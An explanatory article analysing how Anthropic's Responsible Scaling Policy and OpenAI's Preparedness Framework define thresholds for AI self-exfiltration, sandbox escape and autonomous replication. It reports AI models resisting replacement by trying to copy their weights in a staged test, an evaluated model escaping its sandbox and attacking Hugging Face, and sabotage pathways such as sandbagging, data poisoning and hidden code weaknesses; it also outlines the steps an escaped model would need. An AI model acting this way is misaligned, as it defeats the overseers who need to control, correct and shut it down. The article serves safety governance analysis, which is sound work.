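# How frontier AI developers define self-exfiltration, escape and replication thresholds

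## What is a self-exfiltration or escape threshold?

A self-exfiltration or escape threshold is a level of model ability at which an AI developer has committed, in writing and in advance, to respond, such as by tightening security or halting development. A model reaches the threshold if it becomes able to copy itself off the company's machines, break out of the environment where engineers run it, or keep itself going without human help. Developers that set such thresholds publish them in their safety frameworks, the policies that link dangerous model abilities to safeguards. Anthropic's is its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is its Frontier Safety Framework. Most of the text in these documents covers other dangers, mainly biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

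The idea took shape in September 2023, when Anthropic released the first version of its policy on the 19th and METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general case a week later. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, wanted each developer to state which abilities it could handle safely with its existing protections, and at what point going further would be too dangerous until those protections improved. Much of the appeal was political, since people who expect catastrophe and people who find the worry premature can both agree to stop development only if tests find the dangerous ability. METR also hoped that companies would practice this before governments wrote rules about it. It did not expect voluntary promises to be enough, and it saw the risk that careful developers would slow down while careless ones ran ahead.

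Replication was included from the beginning. METR used it as one of two worked examples and noted that several companies had already promised, in commitments announced by the White House, to test their models for "self-replication". Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The same survey finds that only some of the frameworks cover autonomous replication. The frameworks remain mostly voluntary, though *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law.

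### Three abilities that come apart

Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights to a place its developer does not control. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. In a post excerpted in *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike suggests a rule of thumb that a developer controls a model if it is running on the developer's servers. If it is running on someone else's servers, the developer can only contact their owner and hope for a reply. Leike thinks the loss of control is probably permanent, because copies and backups are easy to make and hard to track down.

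A sandbox escape is when a model acts outside the computing environment its developer confined it to, whether or not its weights leave that environment. Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is when a model obtains resources, runs copies of itself and keeps them running without human help.

News coverage tends to run these together. Each can happen without the others:

- An agent (a model that a program connects to tools and runs in a loop) finds a way from its test environment to the open internet and starts contacting outside websites. That is a sandbox escape, but the weights have stayed put.
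- A model copies its weights to an outside storage account, where nobody ever runs them. That is self-exfiltration with no replication after it.
- A thief steals the weights and starts the model on a rented server, where it earns money and rents further machines for further copies. That is ARA, and the model never broke out of anything.

The agent in the first case leaves its weights behind because of how developers usually arrange their computers. Participants in a 2026 forum thread, *but have the weights left the server*, describe a setup in which one server holds the weights and answers requests, another keeps the agent's loop running, and a third executes the code the agent writes. An agent that breaks out of the machine where its code runs would still have to reach the machine that holds the weights, which developers have strong commercial reasons to guard. The participants are outsiders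 reasoning about typical practice, and some of them wanted proof that the separation had held in a particular case. One participant also raised a possibility that falls between the definitions, in which the agent's program could leave without the weights and keep using the model on the developer's servers without permission. The developer would then have lost control of what the model was doing, even though the weights had stayed on its servers.

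Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is defined with the third case in mind, where a thief has the weights. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) requires that a system can do four things on its own: make money, turn money into computing power, install its weights and supporting software on new machines while improving itself, and notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another. The definition explicitly does not require the ability to exfiltrate weights or escape the developer, because the threshold was meant to bound the risk even after a leak or theft, when the thief may be training the model to be more dangerous.

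A few months earlier, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had instead grouped five abilities into one entry, "self-proliferation": breaking out, evading monitoring, earning revenue, buying cloud computing and exfiltrating weights. The label works well enough for a general worry, but it would be awkward as a threshold, because a model might manage two of the five and readers couldn't tell from the text whether it had crossed.

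### What full independence would take

For a model to leave its developer and live on its own, with no human accomplice, it would have to get through a chain of steps:

1. Get out of the environment that confines it.
2. Obtain its own weights and move them somewhere else.
3. Obtain money and computing power, for example through freelance work or cybercrime.
4. Install itself on the new machines and run.
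5. Persist, which means paying the bills, replacing copies that fail and adapting when people try to shut it down.

Sandbox escape covers getting out. Self-exfiltration adds the weights. ARA covers everything from the money onwards.

People can supply any link that the model cannot. If a thief steals the weights, the model does not have to obtain them or get out by itself, and Shevlane and colleagues note that users or hired workers can sometimes fill in for an ability that a model lacks. METR thought there was a chance that replicating systems with even a small number of human supporters would be impractical to shut down. A model that fails at one link may therefore still be dangerous if people help it, and it would be a mistake to assume otherwise. A more common mistake is to treat success at one link as success at the whole chain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research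 Priorities*, a research agenda from August 2026, cites recent experiments on replication and resistance to shutdown as evidence about component abilities. It judged that current systems could not yet cause a full loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Leike thought a model that reached the end of the chain would more likely be a nuisance than seize power. It would need a great many chips and world-class machine learning skill to keep up with the laboratories, so it would probably become outdated, and might settle into some niche, quite possibly a criminal one, that paid for its servers. Kinniment and colleagues were more worried about what a system could do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, some of them working on better versions of themselves. The disagreement is mainly about whether an escaped model could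 improve itself. Leike argued that if it could, its original developer could use the same ability with more hardware.

### The four pieces of a threshold

A working threshold has four pieces: a described ability, an indicator test, somebody who decides, and a consequence.

The described ability is a sentence or two about what a model can do. For ARA, it might be little more than the four items in the definition by Kinniment and colleagues. The only way to measure such an ability directly would be to release a model into the world and see whether it survives.

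Developers therefore use an indicator test, an evaluation whose score they take as a sign that the model may have the ability. Kinniment and colleagues built an early one from twelve tasks, including finding a password in a file system, setting up a small open model on a rented server and carrying out a phishing attack on a volunteer. They chose tasks that they believed to be easier than real replication, so an agent that fails most of them is very probably incapable of ARA. Kinniment and colleagues concluded this about the agents of 2023, which completed only the easiest tasks. However, an agent might pass all twelve and still be incapable of ARA. Easy tasks can therefore give early warning but also raise false alarms, and METR admitted in 2023 that nobody could be sure of finding measures that gave early warning without false alarms.

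Some indicators are much less directly connected to the outcome people fear. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that the first industry-wide limit on AI capability should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and that one of the measures should be perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Very strong prediction may well accompany behaviour that people cannot follow, but perplexity does not measure that behaviour, so the link needs a separate argument.

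Weak indicators also make reassuring results hard to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) graded published experiments on whether they measured what they claimed to and whether their results would carry over to the real world. It found only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios, which it attributed to immature tests, and it warned against taking this as evidence that the risk is low.

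A test score seldom shows conclusively whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a person or body has to decide. Companies mostly make this decision internally. At OpenAI, for example, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The decision involves more discretion as models improve. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that ruling out one of its thresholds, on the automation of AI research, had come to depend on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

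The consequence is what the developer must do once a model reaches the threshold. In METR's worked example, if a model shows ARA before the developer's security is ready, the developer would restrict the model to extremely secure settings, pause development, or both. A framework can also name an ability without attaching a consequence to it, as OpenAI's does with ARA. The following sections check every framework for all four pieces, and a missing piece can matter more than how strictly the others are worded.

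### How hard the testers tried

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring the ability out. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's abilities, such as by giving it tools, trying different prompts, training it further on similar tasks, or allowing it many attempts.

In the 2023 study, for example, the models had learned to refuse unethical requests, so when an agent declined a task, a human overseer altered the refusal and let the run continue. The overseer did this ten times in the phishing run, for about 6% of the agent's actions, to measure what the agent could do regardless of its inclination. Kinniment and colleagues still cautioned that their results put no upper limit on the risk from the underlying models, because others might fine-tune the models, write better supporting software or build tools that made the internet easier for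 them to use.

Developers sometimes test their models less thoroughly than they should. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations during the first year of its policy had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, where testers take the best of several attempts, and chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. By METR's count, seven of the twelve published frameworks include a commitment to thorough elicitation. Elicitation has also become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. A finding that a model did not reach a threshold applies only to the amount of effort used in testing, so readers need to know how much effort that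 was.

### Ability, propensity and event

Shevlane and colleagues distinguish what a model is capable of from its propensity, which is what it tends to do unprompted. A model may be able to leave its sandbox but have no tendency to do so. Both differ from an actual event, such as a model leaving its sandbox on a particular day.

Willison's *openai o1 system card* quotes a 2024 result from a staged scenario in which OpenAI's o1 model came across memos, supposedly from its developers, that described it as misaligned and due for replacement. In 2% of cases, o1 tried to copy out what it had been led to believe were its weights and overwrite the new model. People often misread this result. It gives some idea of what o1 would attempt under those conditions, but no real weights moved, and the test didn't measure whether o1 could have got past the security around them.

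Thresholds mostly concern ability, and there are decent reasons for this. Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. This approach is cautious, and it still applies if the model is stolen, when the thief may soon undo the good behaviour its developer trained into it. Propensity is harder to measure, especially if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. But once a model can exfiltrate itself, as Leike observed, the question becomes whether it would, which a test of ability can't answer.

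Events fit the scheme worst. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model under evaluation escaped its sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained why the company was tightening its safeguards. It cited that incident and, "separately", some preliminary evidence that an upcoming model might meet one of OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the same day that the company was revising its framework.

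A model can break out of its sandbox without triggering a rule of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that". If an engineer has left a gap in the sandbox, getting through it takes little skill, so the breakout may reveal a good deal about the model's propensities without changing any judgement of its ability. If the developer has already declared the threshold reached, the required safeguards are in place, at least on paper, and a breakout triggers nothing further. And if the threshold covers the full chain, from getting out to surviving unaided, a model can escape its sandbox repeatedly without meeting it.

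## What does Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy say about replication and escape?

Anthropic's policy no longer has a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). Under the 2023 version, a model that showed this ability would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. By July 2026, the company had replaced such rules with a promise to explain, in regular public reports, how large it thinks the risks are and why it is going ahead. The policy has no threshold for self-exfiltration either, but Anthropic discusses it in the reports.

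### A threshold with tests named in advance

The early versions of the policy were based on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes ASL-2 as security that can probably stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 means strong protection against non-state attackers trying to steal the weights, along with safeguards on the released model that withstand persistent misuse attempts.

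In version 1.0, ARA was an ability that would move a model up to ASL-3. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4), the company wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. Version 1.0 also required Anthropic to test its models every three months, use 1% of compute for elicitation, and keep a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the threshold, so that it would not train past the threshold before the next round of tests. For autonomy, the policy named particular tasks as placeholders for a benchmark of "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours".

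In its last round of evaluations before October 2024, Anthropic used different tasks from those named in the policy because it believed they better measured the two-to-eight-hour benchmark. It acknowledged in October 2024 that, on one reading of the policy, this change also required an amendment to the policy. It reported this alongside other lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late and tests in one domain that it had not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that none of them posed more than minimal risk.

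Naming a test in advance is meant to prevent a developer from choosing its test after seeing what the model can do. Replacing the test in good faith weakens that protection about as much as replacing it to avoid a bad result, because outsiders can't easily tell which happened. The word "placeholder" suggests that Anthropic always expected to replace these tasks, and a better test is normally welcome. Still, Anthropic could have met most of this objection by amending the policy before it ran the new tests, as the stricter reading required.

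Anthropic concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its compliance better. It published this admission with version 2.0 of the policy, which no longer required prespecified tests.

### Replication becomes a checkpoint

Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, turned the ARA threshold into what Anthropic calls a checkpoint. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards, but the model would not automatically need them.

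Anthropic explained that it no longer thought these abilities required ASL-3, at least "at the levels we initially considered". That is reasonable for early signs of replication, since a model that can install software on a rented server but can't pay for the server is not much of a threat. Under the original threshold, the company might have had to lock down a fairly harmless model. The qualification leaves open whether a higher level of ARA would require ASL-3 or something stricter. Anthropic created a new threshold for AI research and development rather than raising the ARA threshold to that higher level, reasoning that models that speed up AI research could bring rapid and unpredictable advances.

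By version 2.2, in May 2025, replication had become an example in brackets. Anthropic defined the checkpoint as the ability to do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" autonomously. It called this an important step towards automating AI research and towards other abilities that might deserve similar attention, "for example, autonomous replication". By the time its models reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would do the following:

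- aim to have met the ASL-3 security standard, or be close to meeting it;
- publish an update on its progress at around that time;
- begin testing for the full research threshold "and any additional risks".

Replication presumably falls under the additional risks, but Anthropic did not name a test for it there or say what result would matter. The checkpoint was mainly a shortcut for ruling out the much harder research thresholds, which Anthropic would do if a model could not yet do a few hours of software engineering unaided. Software tasks are a decent guide to whether a model could install and run itself on a new machine, but a much weaker guide to whether it could earn money or keep running while people tried to shut it down.

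Under version 2.2, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. This rule no longer covered replication, because the policy set thresholds only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI research. Replication was also not on the policy's watch list of abilities that might need safeguards later, which included cyber operations.

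Self-exfiltration was missing from both lists as well. It could be said in Anthropic's defence that the security standards covered the danger indirectly, since weights that are hard to steal are hard for anyone to take, including the model. This is only partly convincing. ASL-3 security is designed around people who attack from outside, and a model that does useful work within the company starts from the inside. Version 2.2 moved further from that case, because its one substantive change was to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand. (The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.)

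Anthropic made that change because, at the lower of its two research thresholds (the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher), it expected the danger to come mostly from AI systems carrying out "autonomous internal sabotage", and generally not from stolen weights. On this view, a misaligned model does most of its damage without escaping.

### A policy without unilateral promises

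The research threshold soon became hard to apply. Anthropic acknowledged this in February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, the company had promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the Opus 4.6 report with its decision and replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

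Version 3.0 of the policy, effective from 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the older policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In version 3.4, which keeps this separation, Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

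The policy has a table with separate columns for thresholds, Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations to the industry. The recommendations are stricter than the plans, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concluded that it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

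Version 3.4 of the policy, effective from 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns automated research. The fourth, "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", comes closest to replication and escape. The word "replication" appears only in the changelog, in the entry explaining why Anthropic removed the autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) threshold.

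### "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings"

The threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that can access sensitive assets, and that have some ability to act independently and deceive. Such a system meets the threshold if it could plausibly commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the chance of a later global catastrophe. Nearly every phrase in this definition affects whether an escape would count.

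The systems must be "highly relied on" and have "extensive access to sensitive assets". Both conditions describe how people use a model, which fits the column heading, "Capability or usage threshold". Two companies could run the same model, and only the one that lets it work on training code and safety tests might cross the threshold. That company could get back below it by removing the access. An ARA threshold differs because a model that can replicate keeps that ability wherever it runs. Anthropic doesn't define "sensitive assets", though a model's own weights would be an obvious example.

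The systems must also have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". This is the only part of the definition that describes an ability, and the policy gives no scale for measuring it. The two-to-eight-hour benchmark once gave readers a rough idea of how much autonomy Anthropic had in mind. "Moderate" suggests a fairly low bar, but two careful evaluators could read the definition and still disagree about whether a model had reached it.

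The threshold requires only that it be "plausible" that such systems could commit the sabotage "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". A person might deliberately train or instruct a model to do harm, or a flaw in training might inadvertently give it that goal. The evaluator assumes that the model has the goal and assesses whether it could succeed. This makes the threshold easier to reach, because the model's propensity to pursue the goal is not considered until later, when the developer argues that the model is safe despite its capabilities.

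The harm must be "sabotage", which Anthropic does not define either. It gives two examples of the kind of sabotage it expects in the near term, both by a model that is used throughout an AI company and stays inside it. The model might manipulate how the company trains and deploys its successors, or tamper with the evidence the company uses to judge their safety.

Finally, the sabotage must lead to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". No evaluation can measure this directly, because it is a change in the probability of something that may happen years later. In the same row, Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage. That makes sense for tampering, since engineers who find a corrupted training set can throw it out, but it makes less sense for self-exfiltration. A company might notice the exfiltration within the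 hour and still be unable to recover its weights because, as Leike noted, copies are hard to track down.

The wording therefore treats the three abilities quite differently:

- Suppose an agent breaks out of a test environment and contacts outside websites until someone stops it. This is evidence that the model can act independently and perhaps deceive, which bears on the "moderate capacity" condition. But a model under test is not yet one that people rely on, and a breakout that engineers notice and stop is not the kind of harm the definition describes.
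- Suppose a model that Anthropic uses heavily copies its own weights to an outside server. The conditions about reliance and access are probably met. Whether the copying counts as sabotage, and whether it substantially raises the chance of a catastrophe, depends on what one expects the copy to do next. Someone who agrees with Leike that an escaped model would mostly be a nuisance could say no, and someone who shares the worries of Kinniment and colleagues would say yes.
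- Suppose a thief runs stolen weights on rented machines and the model begins to replicate. Nobody relies on this model for anything important, and it has no special access, so it falls outside the definition almost entirely. The original ARA threshold was designed for this case.

Other parts of the table partly cover the theft of model weights. Under the thresholds on weapons and automated research, developers should argue that stolen weights would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. For automated research, the developer should also argue that its models are unlikely to "autonomously cause catastrophic harm", which is broad enough to include replication. However, the automated research threshold applies only once models can do the work of Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or once AI has helped to double the pace of progress in a way that seems likely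 to accelerate further. A model might be able to survive on its own well before then.

### What Anthropic must do, and who decides

Anthropic promises that its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, will describe its models' abilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It also expects to meet the stricter recommendation, but says it can't guarantee this because models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

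Anthropic recommends that a developer "make a strong argument" that its systems will not carry out this kind of sabotage. While the risk is only plausible, the argument can be simple and rely on what the models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to draw on code review, monitoring, limits on what models can access, and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

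Anthropic commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the automated research threshold. A model that could copy itself out but could not automate the company's research would therefore trigger neither. In other cases, the decision is at Anthropic's discretion. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing, and version 3.1 made explicit that it remains free to do so.

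The safeguards that would most directly stop a model from taking its own weights are also tied to the automated research threshold, and the row on misaligned systems does not require them. They include ambitious security projects and comprehensive logs of AI development, which Anthropic would search for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". This wording treats a model as a possible insider, which the earlier security standards did not clearly do. Anthropic has already begun some of the security projects, so the protections may well be in place before a model reaches the threshold.

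The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and what happens to the models it covers. Internal experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the two officials then approve it. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with certain oversight powers under the policy. The board and the Trust must approve a report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

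The reports are subject to some checks. At least 200 employees see the complete report, and staff can report violations anonymously. Since version 3.2, the Trust has been able to ask for an external review. Otherwise, Anthropic must commission a full external review only when a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. A separate review, roughly once a year, examines whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions. GovAI judged that the reports "still largely rely on self-reporting", and that seems right for replication and escape. Under version 3.4, a reader who disagrees with Anthropic about whether a model could exfiltrate itself can't point to a failed test, and in most cases the policy doesn't require an outside review of Anthropic's conclusion.

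Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company's reports to cover internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment than the models in earlier reports. When Anthropic determines that it is using such a model, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, unless it has already done so. This provision is useful for addressing escape because a model can exfiltrate itself before its developer releases it.

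### The case for arguments over preset tests

Anthropic first argued against preset tests in October 2024, writing that they might miss new risks or be much stricter than the real danger required. Its best tests also changed so often that it made little sense for the board to approve them in advance. By version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic had gone further, saying it could not yet specify in any detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. It had also come to see fixed lists of safeguards as too rigid, for similar reasons.

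The history of the ARA threshold supports some of this. The tasks were out of date within about a year, and Anthropic came to believe that the ability they measured did not require the safeguards tied to it.

Anthropic also kept some numbers in its automated research threshold. Models meet it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches double its expected rate for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision excluded cases in which progress is steady or slowing but would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

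These revisions can also be read as an argument for numerical thresholds. Readers prompted the April change by pointing out that doubling the rate of progress might mean doubling what models can do or doubling researchers' productivity, which are very different. They could find this ambiguity because the policy specified a quantity. It would be hard to find a similar flaw in the term "moderate capacity", because almost any result is compatible with it.

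Anthropic acknowledges the main weakness of its approach, which is that developers may have very different standards for a good argument. It would like outside bodies to judge these arguments, ideally through regulation and in the meantime through auditors or standards organisations. Without such a judge, the company that makes the argument also decides whether it succeeds. A preset test has many faults, but it can at least produce a result the developer did not want. Anthropic could keep most of its flexibility and regain some of this protection by stating, before it tests a model, which findings would change its conclusion.

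Anthropic has done something like this at least once. Its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview has a section on observations that could change the assessment, but the policy does not require one in every report.

### Self-exfiltration in the risk reports

Anthropic has continued to cover self-exfiltration in the reports, although it did not become a threshold. The reports divide the danger from misaligned models into pathways, or routes by which a model's actions could lead to catastrophe. A pilot report from October 2025 already listed self-exfiltration as its sixth pathway. Anthropic gave the unredacted version of that report to METR and to an internal team assigned to find weaknesses in it, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

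In February 2026, "Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" was the fifth pathway in Anthropic's first Risk Report under the new policy. It was fifth again in the April report on Mythos Preview, where Anthropic listed six:

1. Doing deliberately poor work across safety research in general.
2. Undermining particular pieces of safety research.
3. Planting hidden weaknesses in code to help misaligned models later.
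4. Poisoning the training data of future models.
5. Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation.
6. Running persistently inside the company without authorisation.

The first four are forms of sabotage by a model that stays where it was deployed. The fifth combines two steps that can happen separately. Combining them is reasonable for estimating the chance of catastrophe, because weights that nobody runs do no harm, but it is less helpful for a reader who wants to know which step Anthropic believes its models would fail at. The sixth is close to an escape, but the weights stay inside the company, so a definition of self-exfiltration based only on where the weights are would miss it.

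Whether a model could follow any of these pathways depends partly on what it can do covertly. The February and April reports both cover opaque reasoning and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), and the April report also covers keeping secrets. In opaque reasoning, a model works something out without writing down its thoughts where people can read them. This matters for self-exfiltration because a long plan is easier to catch if the model has to write it out. In February, Anthropic described its models' ability to reason this way as limited.

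Evidence about sandbagging is hard to interpret because a model that was very good at it would look like a model that couldn't do it. A report can reduce this problem by also relying on safeguards that work regardless of the model's abilities. The February report describes such safeguards, including monitoring of the code that models submit and security for the model weights. For self-exfiltration, these safeguards should probably count for more than the tests of covert ability.

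Anthropic published its next full Risk Report in August 2026 and raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, it described the new level as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, not to a score on a test of replication or escape. An argued case can easily take account of real incidents like these, but a rule based on a fixed list of tasks would have left them out.

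The new verdict did not mean that a model had crossed a threshold. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, an unofficial digest, Anthropic had already treated the threat of misaligned systems in high-stakes settings as applicable to Mythos Preview and some earlier models. If the digest is right, Anthropic's models had met the threshold some time before, and further evidence could change only the estimate of risk. The policy does not define "low" or "very low", or require any particular response when Anthropic changes its estimate from one to the other. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that the company did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, but was not slowing development broadly.

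## What does OpenAI's Preparedness Framework say about replication and escape?

OpenAI dropped its replication threshold in April 2025, six months after Anthropic did. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, put both replication and self-exfiltration at the highest risk level, where OpenAI would have to stop developing a model until it had enough protections in place. The 2025 version moved autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) to a list of abilities that OpenAI studies without setting thresholds, and has no threshold for self-exfiltration. Sandbox escape comes up mostly under cybersecurity, as one reason to worry about models that are good at hacking.

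### Model autonomy in the 2023 beta

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories. Replication and escape came under "model autonomy". (The other categories were cybersecurity, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.) A model would be critical for autonomy if it could do any one of the following:

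- "profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction";
- "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security";
- conduct AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a way to double computing efficiency.

A model that could exfiltrate its own weights would be rated critical even if it could not pay for a server afterwards. OpenAI reasoned that a model that replicated or exfiltrated itself would be very difficult to control, and might adapt when people tried to shut it down.

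The word "profitably" presumably excludes a model that ran only until somebody's free cloud credits expired. OpenAI explained "minimal human instruction" as not listing explicit approaches, so a person could tell the model to survive but not how. "Under current prevailing security" makes the threshold depend on OpenAI's own defences. The same model could fall below critical after engineers improved security, or rise to it after somebody made a security mistake. This is sensible if the aim is to measure danger, but a verdict from one company or month is a poor guide to another.

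The levels below critical covered replication less well. Medium included models that could rent a cloud server or complete a freelance job, which are early steps towards operating independently. High covered only machine learning work, such as open-ended tasks in a production codebase that would bring self-improvement significantly closer. A model that improved only at surviving on its own would therefore go straight from medium, where OpenAI could release it, to critical, where OpenAI could not develop it further. OpenAI planned to tighten its security against exfiltration by the time a model reached high in any category, but such a model would not trigger that step before it reached critical.

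OpenAI scored models before and after mitigations (risk-reduction measures). It would deploy only models that scored medium or below after mitigation, and continue developing only those that scored high or below. If it expected a model to reach critical, it committed to having enough mitigations ready by then to bring the model back to high. It also wanted "dependable evidence" that such a model would not start critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to, which added a condition on propensity to a threshold otherwise based on ability.

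The beta included a sample scorecard with made-up results. One entry, the "Weights escape eval", asked whether a model could get through any important layer of defence around its own weights. Others covered buying server space and finding freelance work. In the persuasion category, OpenAI imagined testing whether a model could convince employees to copy the weights to a new location. These tests would have been useful, because a model that gets through one layer gives warning before any model gets through all of them, and an employee can do a step that the model can't. But OpenAI labelled the whole scorecard illustrative, so it had not promised to run any of them.

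In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the beta but thought that its critical thresholds, and its high threshold for autonomy, seemed to be set too high. Thezvi worried that a single error at the critical level could be fatal. That objection is particularly strong for self-exfiltration, because a developer that discovers late that a model can get past its current security may already have lost the weights.

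### The split of April 2025

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) splits model autonomy into three parts. AI Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, the class of risk with thresholds and required safeguards. Long-range Autonomy and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation (ARA) became Research Categories. Self-exfiltration has no category of its own.

To be tracked, an ability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

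1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** Evaluations exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm would be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
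5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm immediately, or could do nothing feasible to undo it.

OpenAI says it moved Long-range Autonomy and ARA because their threat models (accounts of how harm would occur) were "not yet sufficiently mature" for the scrutiny that Tracked Categories receive. It thought both deserved more research and might qualify later. It kept self-improvement as a Tracked Category because a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in AI would be a distinct risk that was plausible, new and potentially irremediable, and because OpenAI used different evaluations to measure self-improvement.

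OpenAI doesn't say which of the five criteria ARA fails. It is very unlikely to be the last, because OpenAI warned in the beta that a replicating model would be very difficult to control. Plausibility and severity are more likely. Replication does no great harm by itself, so a threat model has to cover what the copies would do next, and Leike guessed that an escaped model would mostly be a nuisance. Measurement is also a problem, because tests like the twelve tasks of Kinniment and colleagues can rule the ability out but can't confirm it. When OpenAI announced the change, it described Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards", which suggests that measurement mattered a good deal.

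However, OpenAI did not hold self-improvement to a much higher standard. A model reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. No mature test exists for a superhuman scientist, and OpenAI itself calls the speed-up a lagging indicator. It accepted these difficulties because it thought the risk was important enough.

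OpenAI could also have handled an immature threat model as it did in the beta, where it admitted that its thresholds were "speculative" but kept them, intending to refine them as research improved. A poor threshold can cause problems such as false alarms and arbitrary decisions, and a company may reasonably prefer to have none. But uncertainty about how a replicating model would cause harm is a weak reason for having no planned response to one.

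### How the ARA definition reads

OpenAI's definition of ARA lists five abilities. The model can keep itself running, make copies of itself, prevent people from turning it off, obtain what it needs to sustain and expand its activities, and carry out crimes that "collectively constitute causing severe harm". OpenAI joins the items with "and", so a model would need all five abilities to meet the definition.

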